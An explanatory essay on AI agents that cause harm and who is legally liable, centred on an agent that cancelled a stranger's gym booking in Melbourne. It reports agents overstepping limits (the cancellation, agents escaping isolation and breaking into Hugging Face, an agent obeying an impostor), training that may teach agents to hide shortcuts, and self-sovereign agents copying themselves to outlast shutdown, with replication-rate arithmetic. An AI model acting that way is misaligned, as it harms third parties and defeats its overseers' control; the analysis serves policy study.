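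An agent that would get 0.2 points for stopping learns to take a forbidden shortcut that works 90% of the time, unless training also penalises the shortcut. The penalty must exceed 1.4 points if the graders notice half of all shortcuts, and 7 points if they notice only a tenth. A penalty that large may also teach the agent to hide what it does, or to avoid harmless actions that resemble the shortcut.

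Agents could do better by distinguishing a fault from a refusal. An overloaded web server normally returns a different error code from one that is denying permission, so an agent can reasonably retry after the first and stop after the second. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends a blocked agent a message instructing it to find a safer approach and not to get around the block. This keeps some of the benefit of persistence, but it relies on the agent to follow the instruction.

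In Melbourne, however, the gym's server never refused anything, so an agent trained only to respect refusals would have had no reason to stop. The agent had noticed the other person, since its message to Bird described the test as cancelling "other people's reservations". It needed to treat that fact as a reason not to run the test.

Developers also have to decide whose instructions should make an agent stop or continue. Ash obeyed an impostor, and one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped on its own but resumed when another agent prompted it to.

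## Who answers for what an agent does

When training and technical limits both fail, somebody has to bear the loss. The gym member in Melbourne could not have claimed compensation from Andrew Bird's agent. A legal scholar told Harvard Gazette (2026) that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, redresses harms by a person or corporation that answers to a court. The member would have had to sue a person or corporation, and there are several possible defendants.

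| Possible defendant | Reason to hold them responsible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, the user | Set the goal and gave the agent access | Learned of the cancellation only afterwards |
| OpenClaw's developers | Supplied a program with permissive default settings | Gave it away free, and other programs could have done the same |
| Anthropic, the model's maker | Its model chose the cancellation | Hard to prove that better training would have prevented it |
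| The gym and its software supplier | Did not check who owned a reservation | Courts may not compensate for a lost place |

### Intent, negligence and causation

Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that someone who knowingly exploited a flaw to enter another organisation's systems would break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the question is more complex when an agent does it. Australia's offence of modifying restricted data requires that a person intended the change and knew it was unauthorised. Bird found out what the agent had done from its report, so he apparently had neither the intention nor the knowledge. He would have had both if he had then told the agent to remove the next person too.

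Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose similarly treating some agents' conduct as intentional. They would consider how far the agent went beyond its instructions, whether it persisted past obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was used. The Melbourne agent would score highly on the first two factors. But these factors don't settle whose intention it was, which is the harder question when a user, a developer and the model's maker all influenced the result.

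Negligence does not require intent. According to AInauten's *AI agents aren’t legally responsible for any harm that they cause*, the law professor Jeannie Paterson argued after the gym case that whoever deploys an agent can be liable for foreseeable harm. Bird could say that few people would have foreseen the harm in April 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance on agents in May and its advice about the case in August, so a user who did the same today would have a weaker excuse.

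Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Suppose an ownership check costs £2,000 to program, and without it agents wrongly cancel 1,000 places a year at a cost of £10 each. The check would pay for itself in about ten weeks. On these figures, the booking supplier was the most careless party, but the member might still recover nothing from the supplier. Courts in England and Australia rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and missing a class may not count as a loss. Complaining to the gym would be more practical, because the member had a contract with it.

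Causation is difficult because too many people meet the usual test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy was the accelerant and the broken authorisation was the vulnerability. If any one of these had been missing, the member would probably have kept the place.

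A claim against Anthropic would also need evidence about what better training could have achieved. In Aikido's test, the model cancelled a stranger's booking in two runs out of ten. Suppose the true rate is 20% and reasonable training would have cut it to 5%. That training would have prevented three in four of these cancellations, so it would more likely than not have saved this member's place. If training would have cut the rate only to 12%, it would have prevented two in five, and the claim would fail.

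*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that tort law is hard to apply here because the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao distinguishes between using an agent purely as a tool, planning jointly with it, and autonomous drift. The Melbourne case looks like drift if the agent cancelled the place before Bird asked about the waiting list, and more like joint planning if it cancelled it afterwards. Press reports disagree about the order, so liability could depend on the timing of one message.

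### The English view

English law has an answer to some of these problems. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and industry experts. The statement covers harms that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind courts but will probably influence them. The taskforce concluded in July 2026 that existing law needs no special regime for AI, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

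Suppose a site fails at 50,000 requests a minute and 2,000 agents each send 30. Removing any one agent still leaves 59,970 requests, enough to make the site fail, so no single agent's owner made the difference. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English courts can sometimes accept proof that a defendant materially contributed to the damage, which could help when many agents cause harm together. But each defendant must also have breached a duty of care, and sending 30 requests a minute may not be careless.

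According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm, and makers of general-purpose models to be less exposed to liability when somebody uses a model in an unforeseeable or poorly tested way. This is reasonable when a business builds its own product on a model, but harder to defend for someone like Bird, who could neither inspect nor retrain the model.

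### A law of agency made for people

In law, an *agent* is a person who agrees to act for another person, the *principal*. Suppose a principal asks a human shopper only to compare egg prices, but the shopper buys a dozen eggs. The principal can refuse to pay unless the principal gave the shop reason to think the shopper was authorized to buy. The shop may then have a claim against the shopper. When the agent is software, there is no shopper to claim against, so the loss falls on the user, the shop or a supplier of the software.

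Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* says this rule does not cover a truly autonomous agent, because no employee has done anything wrong. A company can still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. It also cannot hand some duties to anyone else. For example, if a hospital's agent harms a patient, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it used the agent carefully, according to Mishcon de Reya.

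Agency law is still a useful source of ideas. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that lawyers and computer scientists both recognise that instructions to an agent are incomplete. Kolt (2026) finds other shared problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has wide discretion. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

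### How electronic contracts bind users

Rules written for simpler programs already let software make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted since 1999, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Australian law also recognizes contracts formed through automated steps that no person reviewed.

These rules don't settle whether the user authorised a particular purchase. A user who has given an agent a card and a shop account will usually find it hard to deny authorising an order, because it comes from the user's own account. The US act lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with a seller's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10 when the program gives no chance to correct it. But that rule covers the person's own error, and may not help someone whose agent ordered 100 by itself.

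What each side knew also matters. In 2017, a fault at the Singapore exchange Quoine led another company's trading program to sell a cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that this broke the contract. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program, since the program always gave the same output for the same input. This approach works poorly for an agent that runs on a language model, because nobody writes its offers in advance.

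### *Moffatt*, AB 316 and the EU directive

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for what it told customers. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's statement to its own customer, whereas the gym member had no dealings with Bird.

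California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) stresses how narrow the law is. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. In a Californian version of the gym case, neither Bird nor Anthropic could win by arguing that the agent acted alone, but the member would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

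The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person therefore has to prove that the software was defective and caused damage, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

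The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Someone could therefore bring a claim if an agent wiped their family photographs, but probably not if it lost them a place on a waiting list. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, which might exclude OpenClaw. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but dropped it.

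English law is less generous to claimants. SCL reports that its strict product liability usually covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing this. For now, someone harmed by a defective agent could claim without proving fault if the agent was built into a robot, but usually not if it was downloaded.

### Strict liability and insurance

A broader form of strict liability would make an agent's supplier or user pay for any harm it caused, even if they had taken every reasonable precaution and the product had no defect. This would affect how much people use agents as well as how carefully they use them. If each task costs strangers an average of 3p despite reasonable care, negligence law doesn't make the supplier or user pay that 3p, so people delegate tasks worth only 1p to them. If suppliers had to pay, they would add about 3p to the price, and users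 would stop delegating those tasks.

The calculation fails if victims do not claim. Somebody who has lost £15 will not spend £50 to recover it, and many victims never learn that an agent was involved. If one victim in ten claims, the supplier expects to pay 0.3p per task instead of 3p. A regulator that could fine a supplier for the total harm would handle small, scattered losses better than strict liability does. Strict liability suits large losses with an obvious victim, such as a deleted customer database.

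Liability also achieves little if the defendant has no money. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would help victims and give insurers a reason to charge less for agents with good safeguards. But agents that share a model are difficult to insure because they can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a £10,000 loss. Claims average £100,000 a year. If the agents fail independently, claims exceed £200,000 in fewer than one year in 500. If they all fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and £10 million about once a century. A premium of £100 per agent covers average claims either way, but if the agents fail together, the insurer needs access to a hundred times the average year's claims.

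### Duties of loyalty

A human agent must put the principal's interests first. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that the way AI agents work prevents them from fulfilling this duty or the related duties of disclosure, care and obedience. It also argues that legal liability cannot deter AI agents. Another problem is that an AI agent has no single principal, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all influence what it does. Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that such hidden influences defeat the aims of agency law, but would adapt that law to deal with them.

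The simplest adaptation is to put the duty on the supplier, which a court can punish. A supplier could then be liable if its shopping agent secretly favoured sellers who paid for this. Other cases are less clear. In *Agents of Chaos*, a Kimi agent stopped at politically sensitive subjects. The supplier's policy frustrated the user, but a supplier must be free to refuse some requests.

A duty of loyalty to the user does not protect other people and could leave them worse off, since a perfectly loyal agent might take every place its user wanted. The law solves this problem for lawyers by giving them duties to the court that override their clients' wishes. An agent's supplier would need similar duties to the people its agents affect.

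### Licensing

Chiodo and Müller propose licensing systems with a high risk of collision, so that the rules apply before anyone is hurt. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shows how this might work. Under the act, a car can be authorised to drive itself only if a company of good repute and sound finances takes responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat is then immune from many driving offences while the car drives itself. An equivalent rule for agents would have moved responsibility from Bird to a company that could change the software.

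Agents would be harder to license than cars. Regulators can inspect a car model and register each vehicle, but anyone can download an agent and change it in an afternoon. Developers, businesses that deploy agents, cloud companies and open-source projects each control part of what makes an agent safe, so licensing only one of these groups would leave the other parts unregulated. Licensing all of them would burden hobbyists and favour large companies that can afford lawyers.

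It may be easier to require licences only for powerful actions. Regulators already license businesses that move other people's money, and banks could similarly accept payment instructions only from agents whose supplier holds a licence. People could still use unlicensed agents at home to sort photographs. But regulators would have to know which actions are dangerous, and few would have included gym bookings.

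### Institutions designed for agents

Penalties work on people partly because a person cannot easily become someone else. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that agents can be copied or replaced, which weakens reputations and sanctions, and would therefore hold their human or corporate operators accountable. Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions whose members are agents. They call for:

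- reciprocal contributions
- authority that people can challenge
- separation of different functions
- independent judgements
- correction of errors
- human direction
- revision of the rules themselves

The first principle addresses the overload that results when papers take little effort to submit. Törnberg suggests that a journal for AI researchers should require operators to earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other papers. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator who submits 50 papers must provide 150 reviews, so the supply of reviews grows with the demand. However, agents could produce careless reviews as easily as they produce papers. Törnberg proposes reviewing the reviews, but checking each one once would double the work to 300 tasks.

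The second principle might have helped the gym member, who needed to learn of the cancellation and the reason for it, and to appeal to someone who could reverse it. Törnberg recommends recording decisions and allowing independent appeals, though mainly for an institution's own members. The Melbourne gym member had joined a waiting list without knowing that agents were using it, so any appeal would have to be open to people who never agreed to the agents' rules.

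These ideas are still largely untested. Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, which researchers can rarely do with human institutions. Such experiments could show which rules stop agents from flooding a queue but, as Törnberg acknowledges, not whether the goals people set for the agents were legitimate. Törnberg also has a stake in the approach, having designed MoltJournal, an experimental journal that applies five of the principles, and still runs it.

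### How much autonomy to allow

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building the most autonomous agents. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model picks between paths, at the third it chooses how to use a tool, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They examined values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and found that risks grow as users give up control. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommend *semi-autonomous* systems, which keep some human control.

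They support this with a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The example is good evidence for human judgement, but those people had independent information. Someone approving an agent's command often has only what the agent shows them.

The case for banning fully autonomous agents is weakest in its definition of full autonomy. If the term means writing and running new code, programmers already use such agents every day and evidently find them beneficial. Mitchell and colleagues also define it as doing so "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to one project. Neither definition clearly covers the gym case, since cancelling a booking through an existing service requires no new code, so a ban could fail to prevent that kind of harm.

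Others would allow wide use of agents within limits. Pattison and colleagues want people to be able to use most services through an agent that declares whom it acts for. Under Törnberg's principles, people set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods without needing approval at every step. This is quite close to what Mitchell and colleagues recommend if full autonomy is defined in the narrower way, because both sides want people to set boundaries that agents cannot cross.

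The main disagreement is about whether such boundaries will hold. Four researchers at Hugging Face wrote the 2025 paper, which warns that agents may override human control. The following year, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, which supports that warning. But OpenAI had left out several ordinary safeguards, so the intrusion is weaker evidence against agents that operate with all of them. A sensible compromise is to base an agent's freedom on how well its limits have held up under attack and whether somebody can undo its mistakes, neither of which a single scale of autonomy measures.

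### Agents with no owner to sue

Every proposal that relies on liability assumes that a court can find someone responsible. The operator of MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous, but was a person who could stop the agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could keep running without a human operator. It would earn money, pay for its own computing, copy itself to new machines and adapt when circumstances changed. No fully developed example exists, though Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, has some of these features.

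Such an agent must first cover its costs. The paper cites an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. That would leave about $32 for everything else, but the two figures come from different systems, and the income might not last. The paper also cites a success rate of 2.5% on real freelance projects as a reason for doubt, but in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same benchmark. Agents can now do much more of the work people pay for, although the benchmark does not measure profit.

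To outlast attempts to shut it down, the agent must also copy itself faster than others remove the copies. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.10 new copies a day and has a removal rate of 0.08 a day. The expected number of copies grows by about 2% a day and doubles in 35 days. If hosting companies raise the removal rate to 0.12, the number halves in 35 days instead.

Early action helps even when the agent has the advantage. If copies multiply and disappear independently, the chance that they all eventually die out is

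(removal rate / copying rate)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of copies at the start. At the first pair of rates, a single copy has an 80% chance of dying out, but ten copies have only an 11% chance. Copies that share a payment account or a software fault would be easier to eliminate together.

Qu and colleagues consider giving such an agent limited legal personality, so that a court could fine it or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They recognise that its creators could use this status to avoid liability, and would also hold liable those who enable or profit from the agent. They also suggest seizing its funds, but a court may be unable to do that if only the agent holds the keys to its wallet. People who intend to disappear will not post a bond voluntarily.

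Hosting companies, model suppliers and payment services could refuse to deal with an agent unless a reachable person or company had posted a bond for it. Qu and colleagues argue that central control would make these agents rarer but wouldn't prevent them, since an agent can move to another provider or country. Making them rarer would still protect many people, but it would do little for someone harmed by an agent that had found a host willing to accept it without a bond.
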